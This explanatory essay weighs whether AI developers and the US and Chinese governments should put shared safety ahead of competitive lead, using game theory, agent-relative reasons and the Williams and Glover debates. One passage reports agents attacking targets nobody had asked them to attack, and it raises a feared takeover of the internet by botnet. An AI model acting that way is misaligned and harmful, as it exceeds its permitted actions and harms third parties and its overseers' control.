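# Whether AI developers and states should put shared safety before their own competitive position

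## What the question asks: rivals, shared risks and two kinds of reason

Several companies, and the governments of the United States and China behind them, are competing to build transformative AI, which would be powerful enough to change economies, warfare and politics on the scale of the industrial revolution. The debate often concerns two stronger forms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across cognitive work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. A competitor that moves faster can gain revenue or power, but it has less time to find out whether a new system is safe. Some of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on everyone, including its builder.

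In practice, competitors face this as a decision about timing. A developer has the chips, data and plan for its next training run (the long computation that produces a new model). It can start now, or it can first spend six months on safety work and perhaps lose its lead to a rival that does not wait. A government that funds or regulates such developers faces the same choice on their behalf.

Shorter versions of this choice came up repeatedly in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and that Anthropic then disclosed its own pause of several weeks, which followed two incidents with its models. In November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had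 prompted the delay and called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-month wait would be about four times as long and could use up a leader's whole margin.

The competitors in December 2026 are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and the states that host them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) sets three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese laboratories, whose models generally trail the American ones by six to 12 months. The companies stand to gain or lose enormous sums. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Anthropic was aiming for a market value of $1.5 trillion in its public offering, while a recent private round valued OpenAI at $1.3 trillion. Goldman Sachs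 expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026 and $636 billion in 2030. Those forecasts assume that Anthropic keeps its customers, but OpenAI, whose revenue in 2025 was nearly triple Anthropic's, fell behind within a year. For the American and Chinese governments, the stakes are security and power. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Each government most fears that the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.

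### Shared risk and competitive position

A shared risk is a danger that would harm all parties, no matter who caused it. Competitive position is an actor's standing relative to its rivals in capability, revenue or power.

The clearest shared risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. In a small example from 2026, involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a botnet would hijack computers belonging to the developer's rivals, and to people in countries that build no frontier AI,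 as readily as the developer's own.

Lost revenue is different, because if Anthropic waits and its customers move to OpenAI, Anthropic's loss is roughly OpenAI's gain. Competitive position is relative, so one competitor can improve its position only by worsening another's. It is also hard to say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and says nobody had a clear answer.

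A company that shares in a risk may still not give it full weight. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use the economists' term "negative externality" for harm that a product does to people who never bought it, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. A company has some reason of its own to prevent a disaster large enough to harm the company too, but it would bear only a small part of the total harm, and it cannot pay out more than it owns.

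Not every catastrophe from AI is shared in the sense used here. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several that could result from a race. A takeover by AI systems with their own goals would ruin both the winner and the losers. A war that one state started to keep another from reaching AGI would probably hurt both. But if the winner used AGI to dominate everyone else, the harm would fall on the losers. This last danger is therefore about competitive position, and it is the one that supporters of racing mostly have in mind.

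### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

A reason is agent-neutral if it can be stated without referring back to whoever has it, and agent-relative if it can't. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), calling the two kinds "objective" and "subjective". Derek Parfit coined the current terms in a 1979 article, according to Hammerton (2017), *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*.

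The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* explains the idea with a phone call. Someone has a reason to phone a friend, because the call would make the friend happy. Perhaps the reason is simply that the call would make *someone* happy. Then it is agent-neutral, and the caller would have just as much reason to ring a stranger who would enjoy the call as much. Or perhaps it matters that the person is the caller's *own* friend. Then the reason is agent-relative, and a stranger with a phone does not have it. Nagel's test is to write the reason out as a rule for any person *p* and any act *A*:

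- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Only the rule about friendship mentions *p* in its "if" clause, and that makes it agent-relative.

Suppose a government could lower the chance of an AI-driven attack on hospitals by delaying a training run for safety work. If its reason is that the delay would save patients' lives, foreign patients count as much as its own, and Beijing has the same reason as Washington. If its reason is that the delay would save the lives of *its* citizens, each government has a reason that the other lacks. In Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. Competitors who each want to be ahead cannot both succeed, but competitors who both want fewer deaths share the same measure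 of success, even though they may disagree about the means.

Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish, and agent-neutral reasons need not favour slowing down. Hammerton contrasts the agent-relative rule that each agent must care for her children, which is hardly selfish, with the agent-neutral rule that each agent must ensure that children are cared for by their parents. Similarly, the rule that each agent must not kill innocent people is agent-relative because it concerns what the agent herself does, while a rule to minimise such killing is agent-neutral. An agent-relative prohibition might forbid a developer to endanger the public even if a rival would do worse. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead because they expect the whole world to fare better that way has an agent-neutral reason. A shared risk gives reasons of both kinds, since a developer's staff can want to avoid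 a disaster both because people would die and because they themselves would die.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Parfit named the dilemma in the title of a 1979 article and later argued that theories which give people different aims can defeat themselves in such situations. Here, defecting means racing, or letting the aim of getting there first drive one's main choices about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent how supporters of racing see the contest. They reject this picture, and they warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact size.

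| | Side B restrains | Side B races |
|---|---|---|
| Side A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Side A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because a side that trusts the other's promise still gains by breaking its own.

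If the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, neither choice is dominant any more. If B races, A should still race, for 2 instead of 0. But if B holds back, A now gets 5 by holding back too and only 4 by racing. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, but loses by cooperating alone. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by changing its choice unless the other does too.

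A's best choice then depends on how far it trusts B. Askell and colleagues state the general rule that cooperation is rational when its expected value exceeds that of defection, given the probability *p* that the other side will cooperate. With the new numbers, restraint is worth 5*p* to A and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* is above two thirds. In the original dilemma, the same calculation would require a probability greater than 1, so racing is better however much A trusts B. These thresholds only illustrate the logic and are not estimates for Washington or Beijing.

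Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their own stag hunt by changing other numbers as well. In their final table, mutual restraint is worth 5, racing alone 3 and mutual racing 1, because they think cooperation offers more, and a race less, than supporters of racing suppose. On those figures, restraint is A's better choice if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is more than one in three. Cutting the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 would not have been enough alone, because if B raced, A would still get 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. For that change to be enough, the shared danger would have to make a mutual race worse for A than being left behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that possibility, since human extinction may be worse than domination by an adversary, but they do not include it in their numbers.

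Real competitors also have more than two options, and they meet more than once. They can vary how much they spend on safety, watch what the others do and respond. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition can bring a prisoner's dilemma closer to a stag hunt, because the prospect of future cooperation makes restraint more valuable today and the threat of retaliation makes cheating less valuable.

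The payoffs also depend on what each side cares about. Suppose A cared about B's gains and losses as much as its own, and the numbers could be added. In the original table, mutual restraint would then be worth 6 to A and every other outcome 4. A would hold back if it expected B to do so, and would have no preference if it expected B to race. The dilemma arises because each side weighs only its own payoff. Even the sums leave out nearly everyone, because they count only the competitors.

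### Three senses of "should"

The question of whether a developer should wait six months can be about the developer's own interest, the duties of its leaders' role, or impartial morality, which counts everyone's welfare equally. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate self-interest from morality and argue mainly about self-interest, because they consider the claim that racing serves a nation less demanding than the claim that racing is right. The duties of a role need separate treatment, since what an executive owes shareholders or a president owes citizens can differ from both self-interest and impartial morality.

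An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that by waiting six months to launch, a company would lose a third of its customers but lower the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a thousand. In purely financial terms, that reduction in the risk of its own destruction would be worth about $1.5 billion to a company valued at $1.5 trillion. A third of Anthropic's expected revenue for 2026 is more than ten times as much, so the company's interest favours launching. A president with about 340 million citizens to protect would count about 340,000 lives saved in expectation, but would have to weigh them against any danger to those citizens from a rival that pulled ahead. From an impartial moral standpoint, waiting would save about eight million lives in expectation, and the company's revenue would matter only so far as it made somebody's life better or worse.

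People inside the companies also mix these senses. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some employees of the two companies fear executives will put profits before safety. Their complaint could be that the executives are misjudging what is good for the business, failing in the duties of their office, or wronging the public. A reply to one of these complaints need not answer the others. The complaint about office is especially open to dispute at Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose besides profit.

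### Five answers

Most of the answers concern some form of restraint. Unilateral restraint means slowing down or stopping whether or not rivals do the same, and conditional restraint means doing so if and only if they do. Pacing is a mild form of restraint that slows the growth of AI capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A person can hold more than one of these answers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends both competing carefully at the front and pacing in coordination with others.

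- States should keep the lead, because a rival that overtook them could use a decisive strategic advantage against their citizens.
- A careful developer should compete at the front, where it can start what Anthropic calls a race to the top, competition in which one firm's safety practices lead others to adopt them.
- Competitors should hold back for their own sakes, because a race endangers even the side that wins it.
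- Competitors should put shared safety first because morality requires it, either by counting every life equally or by forbidding anyone to put others in grave danger for the sake of an advantage.
- Competitors should hold back on condition that their rivals do too, and should accept checks that let each side see what the other is doing, such as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems and processes.

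## The case for states keeping the lead

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk said the same day that they shared his concerns. The American government refused. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He then wrote online that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because losing the race to China would be "a threat to every single American".

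Trump's refusal came partly from disbelief. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and promised that robots would not take over the world. Anyone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no shared risk to weigh against the lead. A stronger position is that a state should put its lead first even though the danger may be real.

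### Four premises and a conclusion

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took that position in 2024, in a forecast of the coming decade that reportedly found influential readers in Washington. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he wrote, and in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him in order to disagree, trace the view to four premises:

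- It is technically feasible to build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
- Whoever controls such AI while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who holds that advantage.
- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, a state that slows down makes it more likely that its rival gets there first. The loss could be permanent, because a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could stop everyone else from catching up. If the rival slows down, the state still gains by getting there first. The state should therefore avoid rules that hold back its own developers and try to hold back its rival's.

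The conclusion also depends on how much danger racing adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 30% to 20% but raises the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries from 5% to 10%. Racing is then worthwhile only if domination would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. Supporters give two further reasons to race. First, safe AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone those benefits. Second, safety research may depend on progress at the frontier, since researchers need powerful models to study and could eventually use them to help with the research. If so, slowing down would slow safety research too.

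The case depends most on the premise about decisive strategic advantage. If it is false, a state that fell behind could catch up later or join with others against the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, stated the premise in its strongest form in September 2026. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, and he added that even the large American defence budget would not help. He was just as sure that China was racing. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said in remarks reported in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

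The administration's main policy document, *America's AI Action Plan*, promises a smaller prize. Published in July 2025, it sets out a programme for winning what it calls a race for global dominance. The introduction, reprinted in part by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won without gaining control over the Soviet Union. Trump's preamble, as quoted by Harvard Kennedy School, goes further and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, objected that nobody had said where the race was going, which would make it hard to know when the country had won or whether the prize was worth what it lost on the way. If the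 prize is standards and export markets, a country can survive coming second, and it would be hard to justify putting everyone in much danger to avoid it.

### National interest and the good of the world

Two different reasons can support the premise that it matters who wins. The first is national interest. On its website, the administration promises that its plan will bring flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people", and Johnson and Bessent also spoke of danger to Americans. Such reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they depend on whose interests are at stake, and the Chinese government has equivalent reasons to want China to win. They hold even if the United States is no better governed than China and would be no kinder in victory, so they give a Brazilian or a Kenyan no cause to hope that either side wins.

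The impartial version rests on an agent-neutral reason, which is that the world would be better off if this side won. Amodei appealed to both kinds of reason when he wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger "the United States and the world". Aschenbrenner's "free world" falls between the two, since it covers more than one nation but not everyone. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the impartial version has to show that an authoritarian state might use its advantage to end free elections and make totalitarian control permanent, while a liberal democracy might leave other countries alone or help them become democracies. If that difference is large and likely, even someone with no attachment to the United States has a reason to want it ahead.

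Anyone who argues this way must also count the harms impartially. A racing state exposes billions of people outside its borders to shared risks, and those people count as much as its own citizens do. A decisive strategic advantage would also remove every outside check on the state that held it, so anyone comparing two governments has to consider how they and their successors would behave over the long term, once nobody could resist them. Courts and elections are some reason to prefer a democracy, but only if they survive the concentration of power that winning would bring.

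A supporter of racing can avoid doubts about American conduct by switching to the national-interest version of the argument, and avoid the charge of selfishness by switching to the impartial version. The conditions for the national-interest version are also much easier to meet, at least if a government may put its own citizens first.

### The same argument seen from Beijing

The national-interest argument works equally well for China. The American government has published a plan to win, so Beijing can tell from a public document that its rival is racing. Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, set out a similar outlook in an official magazine article in September 2026, which Cowhig translated into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena of rivalry between major powers,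 and he cites Xi Jinping on the need to keep the initiative. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he also warns that countries with an advantage in AI may use national security as grounds for technology controls and may "monopolize" industry standards.

Much of Chen's article concerns threats to "political security", such as fabricated rumours and foreign-run bots that could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. A state is supposed to seek the lead to protect its people, but those in power can also be acting in their own interest.

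China's diplomatic language is very different. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should work together to keep AI secure and controllable. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in the city, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The ministry first responded to the American pacing proposals on 14 September, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Asked about the proposals again the next day, he said that China gave equal emphasis to development and security, and that governments should promptly strengthen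 safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He did not accept or reject a slowdown in either reply.

The state-run *Global Times* was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI in an editorial. Alberto wrongly credits the phrase to Xi. The complaint had some basis. As The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) explains, Amodei wanted a global slowdown but also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If both countries slowed down and only one could buy the best chips, the United States would probably keep its lead, so a Chinese official could share all of Amodei's fears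 about loss of control and still refuse those terms.

None of this proves that China is racing in the sense the argument requires, making its choices mainly to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for that view in China's public rhetoric or the available evidence on its investment. Cowhig's summary of "AI Plus", China's national strategy, also suggests that China is not racing in this sense, because the strategy's six areas concern the use of AI in fields such as industry, health care and government. Chen's later article shows more appetite for rivalry. Still, a government determined not to fall behind may not be trying to finish first, and it might slow down if its rival did. Bessent's flat statement that China will not pause goes beyond this evidence.

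### How a lead could become domination

A better AI model gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage only if three things happen. The leader's systems must first automate most labour, including scientific research, so that thousands of copies can do years of work in months. The leader must then turn the resulting discoveries into weapons or other means of coercion, in large enough numbers to matter. Finally, it must be able to use them against a nuclear-armed rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation.

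The size of the lead matters at every step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Supporters of racing tend to assume that one of these levels gives whoever reaches it power over everyone below. It is also possible that no single level does, and that a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A state would then need a large lead to dominate its rivals, and reaching a level first would make little difference by itself.

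Military production is one obstacle to such a large lead. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On a view like theirs, a country's strength depends largely on how many drones and other important weapons it has, and even a country with better designs needs factories to build them.

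Nuclear weapons also make it harder for a leader in AI to dominate other states. A country whose missiles would survive a first strike can threaten terrible retaliation however far behind it is in software. AI might weaken that protection by helping a leader find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or disable the systems commanders use to give orders. That would take a very large lead, and an adversary that expected it would have strong reasons to act early, perhaps by sabotaging or bombing the leader's data centres. Such an attack would be extremely dangerous for both sides, but the possibility of one makes it less likely that a leader could reach dominance unopposed.

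Rivals can also follow closely. Repeating an advance usually costs less than making it, and followers can learn from the leader's products or steal its technology. Researchers rate AI companies' security from one to five, where five means a company can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies at two or three, and doubted that a few months' work could get them to four. A state that steals a finished model can erase much of the leader's advantage very quickly if it has the chips and skill to run the model.

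Supporters of racing answer that AI may speed up AI research. If research went ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a rival half a year behind might face weapons it did not know how to counter. Some of the obstacles would also shrink, since the leader's systems could design factories and defend networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive strategic advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the systems that provide it. People are most likely to lose control when progress is very rapid and incautious, so a short lead matters most when the shared risk is also greatest.

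Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would bring domination, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint then no longer gains by racing, but a state with any suspicion should still race, because they keep the payoff for falling behind at 0. Yet if a lead does not bring domination, falling behind is also less harmful, so its payoff should rise. If it rose above 1, their payoff for a mutual race, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

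### How far ahead the United States is

All these arguments depend on the size of the American lead, and estimates vary with what people measure. Gul estimated that Chinese laboratories' models in general were six to 12 months behind. Less precise descriptions suggest a smaller gap. Bloomberg's report on Bessent's warning said China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were nearly as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much. The Korea Times said Chinese models were just as capable by some measures.

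Such comparisons may understate the American lead, because outsiders cannot test the models that American companies have built but not released. They also don't measure computing power. If two countries have equally good models, the one with enough chips to run ten times as many copies is stronger, and American export controls aim for that kind of advantage. Even so, a gap of a year or less is much smaller than the gap between level 30 and level 15, unless AI research speeds up enormously before the follower catches up.

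The Chinese companies have kept up at the largest scale too. In July the start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected it to be the largest open-source model in the world. American officials attribute part of this progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September the FBI and two other agencies accused Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of the practice, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (units of text) from American models since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

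If the agencies are right, releasing better models quickly partly undermines the American lead, because each one gives Chinese developers better outputs to train their own models on. Keeping the lead would then depend less on how fast American companies train new models than on how well they protect the ones they have, and they could improve that protection without speeding up development.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

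Trump has said that winning would help to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). A reasonable argument for this claim is that a country 12 months ahead can spend six of them on safety work and still be in front, whereas a country three months ahead cannot. Export controls and better security would then count as safety measures, because they extend how long the leader can pause without losing its lead. This could explain why Amodei asked for both chip restrictions and a slowdown in the same essay.

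But a lead makes people safer only when its holder gives up some of it by pausing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares the highest level of capability that a developer can handle safely at a given moment with the level it has actually reached. Safety research raises the safe level, and tests show when the developer is about to pass it. The developer then has to stop and wait. If it cannot or will not stop, it passes the safe level despite the warning, and its lead over the next competitor has made no difference.

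A policy of keeping the lead can easily rule out that wait. Each month given to safety shortens the lead by a month, and if a bigger lead is always better, there is never a right time to give some of it up. Supporters could avoid this by saying in advance how large a margin is enough and what evidence of danger would justify using the rest. Qian's conversations in Washington suggest that officials had no such figure. Amodei, however, has argued that if states agreed to limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice "relatively little strategic advantage", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

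The White House left it to the companies to decide whether to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord with Trump that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

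Competition among American companies makes it very hard to use the national lead for a pause. If one company waits six months, another American company is likely to overtake it before any Chinese company does. The United States could pause and still keep its lead, but only if all its companies paused together.

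## The case for a careful developer competing at the front

A company that fears AI is being built too fast cannot arrange a common pause by itself, and if it slows down alone, it may only lose its place to a competitor that worries less. Anthropic's founders decided that such a company should compete at the front and try to change the competition from there. Amodei describes this as a middle way between not building AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and building it recklessly fast.

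A careful company competes at the front because it fears that somebody will cause a disaster that harms everyone, and it expects to make that disaster less likely by competing. A state that wants a national lead mostly fears what its rival would do after winning. The company's reason is agent-neutral, since people at rival companies would also be safer if it were right. But it is right only if others would build frontier AI anyway, they would be less careful, and the company reduces the danger by more than it adds by competing.

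### How a race to the top would work

In the November 2026 part of his essay, Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer has added. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If the risk depends this much on developers, it helps to have careful ones among them.

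One careful company would achieve little if its rivals carried on as before, because any of them could cause a disaster. Anthropic therefore set out to lower the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. The simplest way is to publish better methods of training and testing models, which other companies can copy, and detailed analyses of the risks, which help people outside the industry oversee it.

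Hiring puts pressure on rivals to copy a developer's responsible practices. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Even an executive who cared nothing for safety would have a reason to adopt it, because good researchers would otherwise go elsewhere. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

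His evidence for the hiring effect is his own experience as an employer, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI online as thezvi, reviewed the essay in December 2026 and liked the mechanism, but he noted that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values. Its rivals would then overestimate how much researchers care about those practices. He expects the effects to be good in most cases, but rivals that respond to such signals will adopt the practices that applicants like to mention, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

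Customers' incentives are similarly limited. A business will pay more for a model that is less likely to delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would reach it whichever supplier it chose. Market pressure is therefore weakest on the shared risks that led Anthropic's founders to compete.

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean setting an example that other developers follow, not finishing a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. In principle, Anthropic could succeed at this without ever being first. But he admits to what he calls a real tension. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but it also speeds up the whole field, because rivals work faster to catch up and investors see that there is money to be made. In a footnote, Amodei adds that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully.

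### When joining does more harm than good

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two effects work against each other. Suppose that without the careful company, the first developer to build superintelligence would run a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe. The careful company would run a 10% risk if it got there first, and joining the race would give it a one in three chance of doing so. If its arrival changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall to 16.7%.

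But its arrival makes everyone hurry, including the careful company itself. If the hurry adds two percentage points to the risk, whoever gets there first, the total is 18.7% and joining still helps. If it adds four points, the total is 20.7%, and the company has made the world more dangerous even though it is twice as safe as any rival. Joining stops helping when the hurry adds more than 3.3 points, which is the company's chance of being first (one third) times its safety advantage (ten points).

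A race to the top would raise that limit. Suppose the company's example also leads its rivals to adopt practices that cut their risk by three points. A rival finishes first two times in three, so the example lowers the risk by two points on average, and joining now helps unless the hurry adds more than 5.3 points. Even a company with no chance of being first could do some good this way.

Supporters of competing often overlook the harm of hurrying when they say that others will build the technology anyway. According to Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei made this claim outright in an earlier essay. Even if it is true, the others might build it more slowly. Suppose other companies were certain to build superintelligence, but would have taken two years longer if the careful company had not competed. By competing, the careful company would have deprived safety researchers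 and governments of two more years to prepare.

A small company in a crowded field can reasonably assume that the others would move just as fast without it, but Anthropic is no longer in that position. Alberto judged in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier and that other developers would find it hard to catch up. Losing one of two leaders would probably slow a race much more than losing one of 20 equals.

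Someone could think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still want it to continue, because closing it would not recover the time already lost because it entered the race. If it closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep what they had learned from it, and many of its researchers would probably go to work for them.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers were debating "if I don't do it, someone else will" long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most welfare overall, and Bernard Williams argues against it. Williams describes George, a young chemist in poor health who cannot find work. George has small children, and the strain of supporting the family has fallen on his wife. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that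 researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, but he is more troubled by the reasoning behind it. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so if he refuses and the keener chemist speeds up the research, that counts against George. Williams starts from the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and he thinks the utilitarian leaves out the other chemist, who would be carrying out his own plans.

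Williams connects this thought with integrity, in the sense of acting from what one most deeply cares about. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons. The utilitarian asks him to set that opposition aside because somebody else happens to be enthusiastic about them, and would ask him to take it up again if that person moved away. Williams's complaint is that George would have to treat his own convictions as one more item to be added up. This is different from complaining that the job would make George miserable, since a utilitarian could count his misery and might still find it outweighed.

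Williams does not think people should always refuse to take part in something bad. In a companion story, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot 20 villagers. Their captain offers to free 19 if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes that Jim probably should, although he denies that the answer is obvious. Defenders of competing at the frontier could say that they are more like Jim than George, since so many lives are at stake. But Jim knows exactly whom he will save, while a careful developer can only estimate the good it will do. Jim's accepting also does not make the captain round up more prisoners, whereas a developer may make the danger worse by taking part.

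George's integrity is at stake because he opposes the work itself. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases, so building it carefully is his own project and he gives up no principle by doing it. The objection matters more for an employee who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose model of safe capability levels came up earlier, comes close to that view. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains why he joined the company in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He believes that frontier AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying or disempowering humanity, and that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took the job anyway because he tentatively judged that Anthropic did more good than harm, and he gave most weight to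 the difference he could make himself. If Williams is right, Carlsmith could also have refused without having to prove that refusing would lead to a better result.

George's case also differs from a company's because he would fill a post that already exists and keep a worse candidate out of it. A new company does not take a rival's place in the same way, because the rival carries on with one more competitor. George helps by being less zealous than the man he replaces, whereas a company must be very good at building AI to influence the industry. Its individual employees are more like George, since somebody else would probably have taken their jobs.

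### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* defends the utilitarian approach to acts that someone else would do anyway. He starts with a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but who correctly says that another scientist will do the work if he does not. Glover notes that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a torturer for the South African police, since somebody else can always be found for those jobs. Still, he thinks the excuse is sometimes valid. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), his position is that an act is not wrong if it would really make no difference.

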